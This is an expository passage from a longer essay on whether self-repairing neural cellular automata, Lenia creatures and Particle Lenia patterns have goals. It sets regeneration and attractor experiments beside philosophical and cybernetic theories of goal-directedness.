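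A more recent system also regrows damaged patterns without having been trained on damage. Pajouheshgar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Cellular Automata*, wanted sharper images than an NCA can normally produce. Doubling the width of a grid quadruples the number of cells and doubles the number of steps an influence needs to cross it. They therefore kept the automaton on a coarse grid of 96 by 96 cells and added a second small network that converts the cells' states into an image of 768 by 768 pixels. They trained the system with a pool but without damage, yet they report that the images regrow after severe damage. In *Show HN*, a Hacker News discussion of the system, the developer who posts as esychology confirmed that the training included no damage and called the regeneration purely emergent.

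Models may regenerate without being trained to because growth from a seed already consists of filling empty space next to live cells, and a cell at the edge of a cut is in much the same situation as a cell at the edge of a half-grown lizard. The training pool also contains many flawed lizards, so a persistent model's training includes small corrections. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, and it doesn't account for why some growing models regenerate while others explode. Whatever the explanation, a pattern's ability to repair a particular injury is poor evidence that it was trained to do so, which matters if the training is supposed to be the source of a goal.

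### A gecko that switches colour

The gecko that healed in the wrong colour comes from Stovold's 2023 work. Stovold gave every cell a seventeenth channel, which the network could read but not change. The signal to change colour set this channel to 1 in a single cell for a single step. Each round of training replaced the three worst of twelve geckos with new seeds. Some of the others continued without the signal, with their current colour as the target. The rest received the signal, and their target switched to the other colour at the same moment.

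An early version, meant to switch between green and red, turned red at the first signal and green again at the second, then stopped responding. The second green figure looked like the original but must have differed from it in the hidden channels. Stovold fixed this by sending repeated signals during training, and the improved version kept switching through as many as 28 signals in informal tests.

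Stovold and colleagues later checked whether the gecko returns to the same green state each time. They ran it for 20,000 steps, sent the signal every 150 steps, and recorded the whole grid at each step. The grid had 60 by 60 cells with 17 channels each, so each record was a point in a 61,200-dimensional space. To plot the path through this space, they used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. Theirs compressed each grid to two numbers, which served as its coordinates on a flat map called the latent space.

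They did this for the network at several stages of training. After 1,000 and 2,000 epochs (rounds of training), the path on the map ran from the seed to a green gecko and ended at a blue one. At about 4,000 epochs the error score changed abruptly, and from then on the map showed a closed cycle in which the green gecko turned blue and then green again.

A path that looks closed on a flat map may not be closed in the original data, just as a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above. The green geckos might have differed from one round to the next in a direction that the map had flattened out. To check, the researchers applied persistent homology, a method from topology, to the original high-dimensional data. The method places a ball around every data point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls meet, they join into larger shapes, some of which enclose holes. Holes that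 close again almost at once are noise, while a hole that stays open over a wide range of ball sizes reflects the real shape of the data. There was no large loop at 1,000 and 2,000 epochs, but there was exactly one at 4,000 and 10,000, so the path does close. Tiny differences between successive green geckos are still possible, because the method would miss a staircase with its turns very close together. The balls would bridge the gap between one turn and the next long before they closed the hole in the middle.

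### Damage at step 600

In one run, damage at step 600 turned the blue gecko green, and it stayed green until the run ended. In a second run, the researchers kept sending the signal every 150 steps after the damage. The gecko had too little time to settle between signals, and its path spiralled between the two attractors instead of retracing the single loop.

To find out why the damaged blue gecko became green, researchers drew field lines on a flat map of the automaton's states. They picked points across the map, reconstructed a full grid from each one, ran the network on it for a few steps, and marked where the new grid fell. The resulting arrows show which way the automaton moves a state from each part of the map. Arrows in the upper part lead to the green gecko, and those in the lower part lead to the blue one. The damage had moved the blue gecko into the upper part, so the automaton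 carried it to green.

The map shows only the general direction in which the grid's state moves. Each point on it represents a great many different grids, and the researchers could reconstruct only one for each point, so the true boundary between the basins may be much more complicated than the one drawn. They also report only one kind of damage, and a smaller hole or one in a different place might have left the gecko on the blue side. Still, the position of the damaged state is enough to explain the outcome. The network was the same for both colours, and the gecko's colour before the damage could affect the outcome only through whatever trace of it remained in the surviving cells.

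The training also gave no reason to expect the gecko to regrow in blue. Stovold replaced the damage used in the regenerating regime with the signal, so this gecko was apparently never trained to regrow at all, let alone in the right colour.

Another of Stovold's 2023 experiments produced a similar result with legs. One network learned to grow sixteen green geckos, one for each combination of present and missing legs, with four values in the seed specifying which legs to grow. Stovold grew four-legged geckos and then removed either one leg or both left legs and part of the body. The damage healed within 40 to 50 steps, but the result was often a different gecko. Cutting off a leg leaves a grid that closely resembles a three-legged gecko, which was also one of the targets. Stovold concluded that the cells did not store which gecko they belonged to and that the automaton depended on the remaining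 shape.

### Whole grids and single cells

The colour-changing gecko has a simple landscape of two attractors and a loop between them, but only if each point represents a whole grid. Stovold and colleagues also mapped a million states of individual live cells from the same simulation. That map has many clumps that each look like an attractor, and which clump a cell ends up in depends on its neighbours.

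Both maps are correct. While the gecko is still and green, the whole grid stays close to one point. The same gecko contributes hundreds of points to the map of cells, because a cell on the outline settles into a different state from a cell in the middle of the back. The researchers attribute this contrast to training, which scores only the whole picture and so requires simple behaviour only at that level. Calling the clumps attractors also requires care, because a cell's neighbours help to determine its next state, and it returns to its clump only if they do roughly what they did before.

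The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on single cells, so that it described each cell by a few active features out of a large set (here between five and eight out of 1,088). When they averaged the features of all the live cells at each step, the averages traced out the cycle between green and blue. Averaging the cells' colours would also separate a green gecko from a blue one, although it might not reveal the separate routes between them.

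The landscape of a whole grid can be complicated when it holds several geckos, because each combination of their states is a different state of the grid. If each gecko can be either of two colours, two geckos have four combinations and ten have 1,024. Stovold and colleagues found that their methods began to work less well as the number of combinations rose, even though each gecko behaved as it did alone.

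When Masumori and colleagues damaged their lizard in one place, cells far from the cut also departed from their usual states. Some cells at an intermediate distance were furthest from normal only after a delay. Part of this delay is unavoidable. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) points out that information in an NCA travels at most one cell per step, so a cut can't affect a cell 20 cells away for at least 20 steps. Individual cells then returned to their earlier course, much as the whole lizard did. A local cut therefore disturbs most of the body, and the regrowth a viewer sees is only part of the recovery.

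### The right picture in a different state

In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) found that a healed gecko with the right shape and colour has sometimes not returned to its old attractor. They trained three copies of the original green gecko with a pool and damage, starting each from different random numbers. Every cell updated at every step, both during training and afterwards, so chance played no part in how a trained gecko moved or healed.

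None of the three copies settled into an unchanging grid. The first completed the picture by step 60, but its state kept drifting until about step 1,000 and then entered a repeating loop too small for a viewer to notice. The other two changed in more complicated ways, apparently combining several rhythms that never line up exactly.

Next, the researchers estimated how fast two nearly identical states move apart or together. The measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two states start at a small distance δ₀, their distance after t steps is about

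δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt)

A positive λ means that small differences grow, which indicates chaos, and a negative λ means that they shrink. The estimates were 0.0, −0.005 and −0.009. At −0.009, a small difference halves about every 77 steps. The zero for the first copy fits its loop, because a push along the loop leaves the gecko slightly ahead or behind by an amount that neither grows nor shrinks. The gecko's position on the loop is a free variable, like the marble's position along the gutter.

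After slight noise, the first and third copies, the only two with results shown, returned to their old motion, as expected from these numbers. After large circular cuts, the gecko's picture always came back, but the state sometimes settled into a second pattern of motion. In the first copy, this second pattern was 0.6 units from the original, about 35 times the width of the original loop, while a gecko that returned to its original motion came within 0.0009 units. In the third copy, the distances were 1.7 and 0.004 units.

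Kvalsund and Stovold suggest that the second pattern is a separate attractor, and that different injuries may lead to different ones. This is possible because the training constrains only the visible channels, so any number of hidden states can go with the same correct picture. They tested only one design, without its usual random updates, and haven't shown that the second pattern lasts indefinitely. But the finding affects how to interpret other reports of recovery. Pajouheshgar and colleagues, for example, write that their damaged pictures return to the same attractor, and they illustrate this with images. Confirming it requires measuring the hidden channels, because the gecko can look the same again without being in the same state.

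### Injuries and neighbours that defeat repair

No lizard pattern can recover from every injury. If the whole lizard is erased, the grid stays blank, because a cell with no live cell around it stays dead. When part of the lizard remains, the size of the injury affects whether it recovers. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes networks trained to produce repeating textures, rather than single figures, and to repair holes in them. Their repairs become less reliable as the radius of the hole increases.

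Repair also depends on where the damage falls. In the high-resolution system of Pajouheshgar and colleagues, esychology described regeneration as somewhat brittle, particularly after damage to the centre, and one visitor to the demonstration destroyed a cat with five swipes of the eraser. Repair that emerges without training is apparently weakest at the centre, which is also where Mordvintsev and colleagues found that training on damage helps most. These pictures grow outwards from a seed in the middle, so the central cells may supply something that the outer ones need to keep their places, but the evidence here comes mostly from people playing with a demonstration.

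A gecko can also break down without being cut, if another gecko grows beside it. In *Identity Increases Stability in Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold (2025) describes tumour-like growths that sprout from the body and begin to form new geckos. Stovold trained three networks, each with one extra channel. The first had no constraint on this channel, the second had to set it to 1 in every live cell, and the third had to copy the seed's value into every live cell. All three trained on geckos that were alone on the grid. Stovold then grew 560 pairs of geckos with each network, varying the distance between the seeds and the delay between planting them. After 1,000 steps, Stovold compared each pair with an image of two intact geckos.

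Pairs from the two constrained networks were more consistent and generally closer to the ideal image, though the improvement was modest and depended on the distance. The geckos benefited even when their marks had the same value. Some geckos, especially from the third network, shifted sideways after growing into a neighbour's space and kept their shape, although no training had included this behaviour.

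The error score counted these shifts as failures because the gecko was no longer where the ideal image had it. Stovold argues that a gecko that moves to keep its shape is just as stable as one that stays put. This again raises the problem of defining "the same creature". The update rule supports Stovold's answer because it is identical across the grid, so the gecko can keep its shape in any position, as Lenia's creatures can. Its orientation is usually constrained, however. A standard NCA cell receives separate information about horizontal and vertical changes, so the grid has an upright direction, and a gecko can't simply turn away from its neighbour as an Orbium turns away from a mask.

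### Regrown robots that have to walk

A regrown picture of a lizard can be judged only by how it looks. In *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata*, Horibe, Walker and Risi (2021) used NCAs to grow bodies that had a task, so they could test whether a regrown body still worked. Their simulated robots are made of small cubes, or voxels, on a 9 by 9 by 9 grid. Some voxels are muscle, which expands and contracts rhythmically, and others are passive material with one of two stiffnesses. An NCA grows the robot from one voxel in ten steps, and a physics simulator then measures how far it travels in half a second. They found good networks by artificial evolution, keeping the best performers in each generation and randomly altering copies of them.

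They then removed one side from each of three robots. The networks that had grown the bodies did not regrow them, and the robots didn't recover their movement. The lizards had regrown without being trained to, but the robots' networks had been trained on only ten steps of growth from a seed, with no pool, which is closest to the growing regime. The researchers had to evolve a second network for each robot and switch it on after the damage. They scored these networks by how many voxels matched the original body.

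| Robot | Match with original body | Distance before damage | Distance when damaged | Distance after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped | 86% | 40.4 | 27.2 | 36.7 |
| Tripod | 99% | 44.5 | 1.6 | 20.3 |
| Multiped | 90% | 42.7 | 5.4 | 11.7 |

Distances are in voxel lengths. The biped's match is uncertain because the paper also gives it as 696 of 729 voxels, which would be 95 per cent.

The tripod regrew with only one wrong voxel but travelled less than half as far as before the damage. The biped had the lowest match percentage and moved almost as well as before, though it had also lost the least. Of the distance they lost to the damage, the biped regained about 72 per cent, the tripod 44 and the multiped 17. The match percentages also overstate the repair, because empty voxels count as matches. The outer layer of the grid is always empty, so 386 of the 729 voxels match whatever the network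 does.

Horibe and colleagues selected the second network for shape alone, and it restored mostly shape. The robot regained movement only to the extent that movement depended on the features the score measured. The repair was not part of the robot's original dynamics. The first network did not return the damaged body to its earlier form, and recovery began only when the experimenters replaced it with the second.

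## Convergence as a goal, and the ball in a bowl

According to the deflationary argument, convergence to an attractor is too common to be a sign of a goal. Heylighen instead bases a theory of goals on this convergence. In his theory, a goal is an attractor of a system far from equilibrium, and a system can have a goal without a designer, a vital force or conscious intention.

Earlier writers had proposed several signs of goal-directed behaviour, and Heylighen argues that attractors explain them all. Most of these explanations follow almost directly from the definitions.

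- Equifinality holds because every state in a basin leads to the same attractor.
- Plasticity means being able to reach the end by different routes. States on opposite sides of a basin lead to the attractor along different paths.
- Persistence means making up for disturbances. A perturbation that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting state.
- Concerted action means that the parts work together towards the end. An attractor is a state of the whole system, so the parts must change in ways that fit together for the system to arrive there.

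None of this requires the system to be far from equilibrium. The marble in the bowl has equifinality, plasticity and persistence, and a tray of marbles connected by springs arguably has concerted action as well. Only the clause about equilibrium excludes them. According to Cool and colleagues, Heylighen added it because people don't intuitively think of a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed.

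Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) write in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* that reaching and maintaining a goal state takes active intervention and a continuing supply of energy, whereas a ball settles at the bottom of a pit without either. They contrast a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag to a port upwind. A marble in a bowl is hard to place in this contrast because it only yields to outside forces, like the leaf, but ends up in the same place whichever way it is pushed, like the boat.

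### Persistence, plasticity and the pendulum

The problem with the marble predates talk of attractors. Bedau traces the attempt to define goals by the behaviour of systems to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and two colleagues in 1943. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) developed it further. Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Sommerhoff wanted a single account covering people acting on purpose, organisms incapable of intentions, and machines. Nagel approved of that aim and made plasticity and persistence the two main tests.

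An Orbium passes both tests for its shape, at least if the disturbances are small enough, and fails them for its heading. But a damped pendulum also passes them for hanging straight down. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

Nagel solved this by requiring independent variables. The laws of nature don't allow the sideways force on a marble in a bowl to vary independently of how far up the side it is. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms spreads as the engine speeds up, and this closes the steam valve. If a mechanic disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The balance between disturbance and correction therefore comes from how the engine is built, and Nagel took this to be what distinguishes a goal-directed system.

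Bedau objects to each version of this condition. If the system must have at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature qualifies. If it must have two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both restore it. Requiring the two forces to coordinate excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles respond only to the concentration of water, not to each other. If the balance must depend on how the system is built, the marble in the bowl qualifies, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance.

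Lenia creatures would pass several of these tests too. The values of an Orbium's cells can vary independently, and shuffling them would destroy its ability to recover, much as shattering the bowl stops the marble from returning to the bottom. But the pendulums also pass, so passing is not evidence that a system has a goal.

Bedau concludes that a system's dynamics cannot settle whether it has a goal, and that having a goal also requires value. If an animal kept its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, the marble would roll exactly as it would in an ordinary bowl, but its return to the bottom would benefit the animal, so it would be part of a goal-directed system. For an Orbium, the question becomes whether keeping its shape is good for it. Bedau thinks that plants have interests of their own and that the whirlpool in a draining bath has none, although both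 need a steady supply of water. The whirlpool is therefore a counterexample to any theory on which needing a constant supply is enough for having a goal.

Okasha also thinks that no version of the systems approach has succeeded, partly because it doesn't allow for failure. A salmon may swim towards its home stream after the stream has dried up. The salmon then has a goal it can't reach, but an attractor is by definition where a system ends up if nothing disturbs it further. Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may have nothing in common except that they remind people of someone pursuing an aim. The alternative Okasha finds most promising is an inner representation of the end state that helps bring that state about. Lenia's rule contains no such representation, and it isn't obvious where else in the simulation one would be.

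### What being far from equilibrium excludes

In thermodynamics, a system is at equilibrium when there is no net flow of energy or matter through it. A cup of tea at room temperature is at equilibrium. A candle flame is far from it, because the flame lasts only while wax and oxygen flow in and heat flows out. The marble at rest is at equilibrium and a living body is far from it, so the condition gives the expected answer for both.

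It also admits some unlikely systems. A table-tennis ball floating in the upward jet of a hairdryer drifts back to the middle after a gentle nudge, and falls when the dryer is switched off. Its position therefore satisfies plasticity and persistence, and depends on a constant supply of energy. Yet the ball seems to have no more of a goal than the marble. One could object that the dryer blows just as hard wherever the ball is, so nothing intervenes to bring it back. But then the ball is excluded because nothing responds to its position, and distance from equilibrium plays no part in the explanation.

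Heylighen's research group agrees that being far from equilibrium is not sufficient. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a summary of the group's work in Brussels, considers convection cells, the circular flows that form in a liquid heated from below. They are far from equilibrium, but a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them, so the group does not count them as effectively goal-directed. A system must also be resilient, or able to withstand a wide range of perturbations. A wide basin of attraction can provide this resilience, but the marble in a deep bowl also has a wide basin.

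### Whether a simulated pattern can meet the condition

Researchers disagree about whether Lenia meets the condition. Cool and colleagues think it does not. *Semantic Lenia* (Kayama, 2026), which adapts Lenia's growth function to steer the output of language models, describes Lenia patterns as maintaining a balance far from equilibrium. Kayama's reason is that positive growth counteracts decay while negative growth keeps growth in check. This describes the rule accurately, but Kayama uses the thermodynamic phrase "far from equilibrium" without saying what corresponds to energy in Lenia.

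Taken literally, the condition applies to the running computer, which is far from equilibrium because it draws electricity and gives off heat. But a standard Lenia program does the same arithmetic for every cell whether the grid contains an Orbium or is empty, and a program that simulates a ball in syrup also uses electricity. The power supply therefore can't explain why the creature would have a goal and the simulated ball would not.

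The condition might instead apply to something that acts as energy inside the simulation. A gliding Orbium does turn over matter, growing at the front and decaying at the rear. In ordinary Lenia, however, the rules add this matter without drawing on any supply, so the creature has nothing to exhaust. One version of Flow-Lenia is a better match, because its creatures steadily lose mass and have to touch food to replace it. Programmers can therefore make a simulated pattern meet a version of the condition by writing a scarce resource into the rules, and they could do the same for a simulated candle.

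In Principia Cybernetica Web's version of the condition, which does not mention energy, a goal state is one that would not be an equilibrium without the system's intervention. One can test this in a heated room by switching off the heating and watching the temperature fall. It is less clear what to switch off in Lenia. If growth is zero everywhere, the grid never changes, and an Orbium keeps its shape for ever without intervention. If growth is instead −1 everywhere, as it is in empty space, the Orbium disappears within ten steps, so its shape seems to need constant upkeep. The answer depends on which part of the rule one counts as the creature's activity and which as its surroundings, and the rule contains no such distinction. The same is true of the trained lizard, whose picture would freeze if its cells stopped updating.

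Another substitute is whether the system keeps moving once it is on its attractor. A marble in a bowl stops, but an Orbium keeps moving, like a clock's pendulum. Lenia's grid wraps around at the edges, so an Orbium that glides straight across it comes back almost exactly to where it began. No quantity that depends only on the state of the grid can have fallen steadily throughout the trip, so the Orbium, unlike the marble, is not rolling down any fixed slope, however complicated. As a test for goals, though, continued motion gives strange results. A Lenia creature that held its shape while standing still would fail, and the first of Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos would pass only because of a repeating change too small to see.

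Heylighen's group has an abstract theory of its own, which CLEA intends to cover computer programs and artificial life as well as chemistry. It describes a system as a network of reactions that consume and produce various "species", which need not be chemicals. Busseniers and colleagues call a set of species self-maintaining if all its reactions can run without any species running down. Suppose one reaction turns two units of a into one of b, and another turns one unit of b into one of a. Running them v₁ and v₂ times changes the stocks by

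change in a = v₂ − 2v₁
change in b = v₁ − v₂

To keep b from falling, v₁ must be at least as large as v₂, but then a falls. The set is therefore not self-maintaining, even though each reaction produces one of the species. If the second reaction returned two units of a instead of one, running both reactions equally often would keep both stocks constant, and the set would be self-maintaining.

This definition can apply to a simulation because it only concerns bookkeeping. But the same abstraction means that self-maintenance doesn't guarantee that a system is far from equilibrium. The self-maintaining example is a reversible reaction, which can sit at equilibrium in a sealed flask with the forward and reverse reactions running at the same rate. The theory also requires the system to be resilient and to have to act to maintain itself.

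### One scale for the ball and the creature

Cool and colleagues propose dropping the condition, objecting that it excludes systems with rich behaviour. That objection won't persuade someone who doubts that Lenia creatures have goals and who will be happy to exclude them. The better reason to drop the condition is that it means little for a simulation until someone chooses a substitute, and different substitutes give different results.

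The researchers would instead place the ball, Lenia creatures and living things on a single scale according to the structure of their attractors. The properties they list include how many dimensions an attractor has, how strongly perturbations affect its free variables, and what the basin is like near its boundary.

Under the proposal, the ball has a minimal goal, so premise 3 of the deflationary argument, that the ball has no goal, is false. The conclusion that self-repair shows no goal therefore no longer follows. A sceptic loses little, because they can still argue that self-repair alone shows no more of a goal than the ball has. Claiming more for an Orbium requires a way to measure where it falls on the scale and evidence that it is well above the ball.

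The listed properties separate the Orbium from the marble. A marble's attractor in a round bowl is a single point, while an Orbium's has three free variables, two for position and one for heading, and disturbances to its shape can change its heading. But a soap bubble would also score well on them. It regains its round shape after a puff of air, anywhere in the room, though a harder puff bursts it. A puff from the right also moves it to the left, so a disturbance to its shape comes with a change in its position, which is a free variable. Either the scale ranks the bubble near the Orbium, and so measures something other than what most people mean by having a goal, or it ranks the bubble far below, and the difference must come from a property missing from the list.

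The same systems can also rank in different orders depending on which property is used. No small mask on the body killed K6s, so for that perturbation it ranks above the Orbium if being goal-directed means staying in the basin. The Orbium ranks higher if being goal-directed means recovering with a change of heading. A measure would have to weight each property, and Cool and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of a basin can provide such a measure.

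Beni and Friston (2024) instead grade kinds of goal-directedness by the "temporal thickness" of a system's generative model, roughly how far the model extends in time. To place an Orbium on that scale, one would first have to show that it has such a model.

*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) begins with a ball that only rolls downhill, and gives it a score of zero. The ball gets stuck in the first dip it reaches, even if there is a deeper one beyond the next hump. A system scores above zero if something in its internal state gets it lower than that. Momentum can help slightly, by carrying a ball over a small hump in the direction it was already rolling. A system with detailed information about the landscape could climb a particular slope because of what lies on the other side. Watson compares this to delayed gratification and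 regards it as what makes behaviour goal-directed.

Premise 3 still holds on this scale. In a bowl with only one low point, even momentum cannot carry the ball to a lower one. Goal-directedness can therefore come in degrees without the ball having any. The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as lower, and an Orbium has no obvious landscape on which to measure height.

Watson avoids choosing a goal for the whole system by starting with its parts. Many balls might each sit on their own slope, with connections that stop some from descending when others do. If rearranging the connections lets the balls descend further in total, the whole is more of an agent than its parts were. This assumes, as Watson acknowledges, that the balls are supposed to go downhill. Given that assumption, one can measure the improvement without choosing a goal for the whole.

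### Downhill motion in Particle Lenia

Particle Lenia comes close to being Watson's collection of balls. Mordvintsev, Niklasson and Randazzo devised it in 2022 as a version of Lenia without a grid. *Pandora*, a project that scales it up to millions of particles, describes each particle as creating a field around itself and responding to the fields of the others. The particles form clusters, rings and worm-like shapes.

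Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, write the rule for the position pᵢ of particle i as

dpᵢ/dt = −∇E(pᵢ), where E = R − G

∇E is the slope of E, so each particle moves downhill at a speed equal to the steepness, like a ball in thick syrup. R is a repulsion from any particle less than 1 unit away. G depends on U, the sum of contributions from every other particle. Each contribution depends on distance and is largest, at 0.022, when the particle is exactly 4 units away. G is highest when U equals a preferred value. If that value is 0.6, a particle reaches its highest G with about 27 others 4 units away.

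These patterns therefore consist of literal downhill motion, which seems to make them the ideal case for the deflationary argument. But each particle moves down its own landscape, not a shared one. The shape of that landscape depends on where the other particles are, so a particle moving down its own can raise its neighbours on theirs.

Two balls on separate tracks show how this works. Suppose that their heights depend on both positions, x₁ and x₂:

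E₁ = 2x₂ − x₁
E₂ = 2x₁ − x₂

Each ball can lower itself by rolling to the right, so both roll right. When each has rolled one unit, its own movement has lowered it by one unit and the other ball's movement has raised it by two. Both are now one unit higher than when they started, although each moved downhill the whole time.

In Particle Lenia, moving particle i changes the total energy by

∂E_total/∂pᵢ = ∇E(pᵢ) + Σ ∂E(pⱼ)/∂pᵢ

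where the sum is over all the other particles j. The particle's motion depends only on ∇E(pᵢ), its own slope, and leaves out the sum, which is the effect on everyone else. This omission does no harm for the repulsion, because two particles that are too close raise each other's energy equally. It can matter for G. Imagine two particles slightly more than 4 units apart, one with U above the preferred value and the other with U below it. The crowded particle lowers its energy by moving away, and the other lowers its energy by following.

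Physicists call such forces non-reciprocal. *Non-reciprocal frustration* (2022) separates them into a reciprocal part, which pushes two particles in opposite directions with equal strength, and an anti-reciprocal part, which pushes both in the same direction with equal strength. The anti-reciprocal part can produce motion that never stops. For example, put two balls on a line. The first ball's energy is lowest at the second ball's position, and the second ball's energy is lowest one unit ahead of the first. If each ball moves toward its lowest point at a speed equal to its distance from that point, they settle half a unit apart and travel along the line forever at half a unit per unit of time. If someone pulls them further apart, the gap shrinks back to half a unit.

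This pair has an attractor with a free variable, and it recovers after a perturbation and keeps moving. Two numbers describe its whole state. It passes the substitute test that distinguished the Orbium from the marble, yet it is hard to see why two balls should acquire a goal by chasing each other. Ceaseless motion on an attractor shows that a system is more than one ball in one bowl, but not that it has a goal.

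Particle Lenia has a similar pattern, the "rotor", an elliptical ring with an empty centre. Horibe and colleagues found that its total energy stays almost constant while the whole ring rotates and oscillates. If the particles were all descending one shared energy landscape, constant energy would mean no motion. The rotor's motion therefore can't be simple descent in total energy, although the researchers suggest interpreting Particle Lenia's behaviour as movement over an energy landscape.

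### Stretching a pattern

Horibe and colleagues tested how these patterns respond to being stretched, a form of damage that removes no particles. They scattered 200 particles at random over a square and let them move for 4,000 steps. They then doubled every particle's horizontal coordinate, making the pattern twice as wide, and continued the simulation to step 10,000. They repeated this 100 times with different random starting positions.

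Before the stretch, the researchers saw three stable arrangements, with average energies per particle of about 0, −0.2 and −0.3. One had a dense core, another a central ring with compartments outside it, and the third a thick band around a nearly empty middle. The stretch raised the energy at once, but it then fell quickly to similar values in all 100 runs. The three illustrated arrangements all turned into the rotor, so none of them returned to its original form.

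An attractor theory of goals allows two descriptions of this result. If the three arrangements were attractors, the stretch pushed the system out of each one's basin, and three goals failed. If the rotor was the only attractor and the others were temporary stopping places, the system reached its one goal from three different states, which is equifinality. To choose between these descriptions, we would need to know whether the earlier arrangements would have lasted without the stretch. Even then, under this theory the goal is identified only from where the system settles, so settling somewhere else can't be a mistake.

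The researchers also varied the preferred value of U and how sharply G falls on either side of it. Across these settings, they found 11 kinds of arrangement before the stretch. The table shows what happened at three preferred values with the same sharpness, with energies averaged per particle.

| Preferred U | Before the stretch | After the stretch | Final energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Dense core in an uneven ring, energy about 0.5 | Spots of low-energy particles | About −0.5 in every run |
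| 0.6 | Core with a spiny outline | Irregularly moving "worms" | From −0.2 to 0.4 |
| 1.1 | Core with a shifting ring, energy 0.2 to 0.4 | All particles stop moving | About 0.5 in nearly every run |

A worm begins as a few low-energy particles that wander through the cluster and take in the particles around them. Horibe and colleagues regard worms as adaptive because they keep a structure while constantly changing shape. They compared settings using the total energy in the last 2,000 steps. They measured how much its average differed between the 100 runs, which they treat as the diversity of available arrangements, and how much it fluctuated within a run. Worms appeared in settings where both measures were high.

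Neither measure records whether a pattern recovered, or what about it stayed the same. Marbles that get stuck at different heights in a rough bowl would score well on diversity, and shaking the bowl would add fluctuation. A pattern that always returned to one steady state would score close to zero on both measures, which is nearly the opposite of how it would rate under Heylighen's theory. The researchers say that the measures still need a more exact definition and that measuring agency directly will require other measures.

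Watson's measure would suit Particle Lenia better than ordinary Lenia, because each particle has an energy that can be checked. The lower energy in the first row of the table doesn't count in favour of the pattern, because the experimenters supplied the stretch. It may only have freed the particles from a poor arrangement, as shaking frees a marble from a shallow dip. The stretching experiment did not compare particles that had organized themselves, into a worm for instance, with the same number of particles in a disorganized arrangement. If the worm's particles reliably reached lower energies than the disorganized ones without outside help, and did so by first passing through higher energies, the worm would score above the ball on Watson's scale.

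## Feedback and setpoints: the thermostat test

A hairdryer blows just as hard wherever the ball in its jet is, but a thermostat measures the room's temperature and adjusts the heater according to how far the room is from the temperature on the dial. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, treated this kind of correction as the sign of a goal.

### Steering by error

The idea comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which sorts the behaviour of animals and machines by a series of divisions. The first separates active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for its own response, from passive behaviour, in which the energy comes from whatever acted on the object, as with a thrown stone. A marble that rolls back down the side of a bowl uses only the energy that the push gave it, so under this scheme it is passive and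 the question of its goal does not arise.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, meaning that the object's present distance from the goal controls what it does next. The behaviour of a torpedo that follows signals from its target is teleological. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct on the way. A clock is orderly but not purposeful, because it has no final condition.

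Steering by error can also make the error grow. Suppose that a hand bringing a glass to the mouth corrects its position in jumps, each 2.5 times as long as the gap it should close. An error of 1 centimetre to the left becomes 1.5 to the right, then 2.25 to the left, and so on. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a similar tremor in patients with damage to the cerebellum, and suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback. The hand steers by its distance from the mouth throughout, but it never settles there, so the mouth isn't an attractor. The cybernetic criterion therefore allows a system to have a goal it fails to reach. Okasha's complaint about the salmon and the dried-up stream was that a theory that identifies goals with attractors doesn't allow this.

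### The clock that stops at midnight

The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), thought the definition of purpose was far too broad. One of his examples, recounted in Nahas's *Organisms as Agents* (2025), is a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January. The clock has reached a final condition with a definite correlation in time to the new year, so it counts as purposeful under the definition. Adding a weight to a roulette wheel would also make the wheel purposeful under this definition.

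The clock is a good objection to the broad definition but not to the narrower one, because no signal from midnight guides a failing clock, and nothing would have corrected it if it had been about to stop at ten to twelve. Goals that don't exist are harder to deal with. In an example that Nahas takes from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, someone hunts for a pin in a room that contains none, so no signals can come from the pin. Taylor raised this difficulty too. The natural answer is to put the reference inside the system, as in a thermostat, whose dial can be set to 20 degrees even if the room never reaches that temperature.

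Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) that purpose must be recognizable from the act itself, without studying or speculating about the structure of the thing that acts. They also accepted the weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass as purposeful. This seems to include too much. A compass needle pushed aside swings back to north much as a pendulum swings back to the vertical, so anyone who accepts the needle has little reason to exclude the marble.

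Another objection, from the philosopher Hans Jonas, is that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose, and a thermostat serves the householder's. Nahas agrees and argues that a goal must originate in an agent who has it. Rosenblueth and Wiener partly answered this objection by arguing that a weapon might reliably home in on things its designers never meant it to hit, in which case its goal would not be theirs. Busseniers and colleagues try to show how reference levels and negative feedback could arise in networks of reactions without a designer. Even if Jonas is right about whose goal is being served, a thermostat works differently from a marble.

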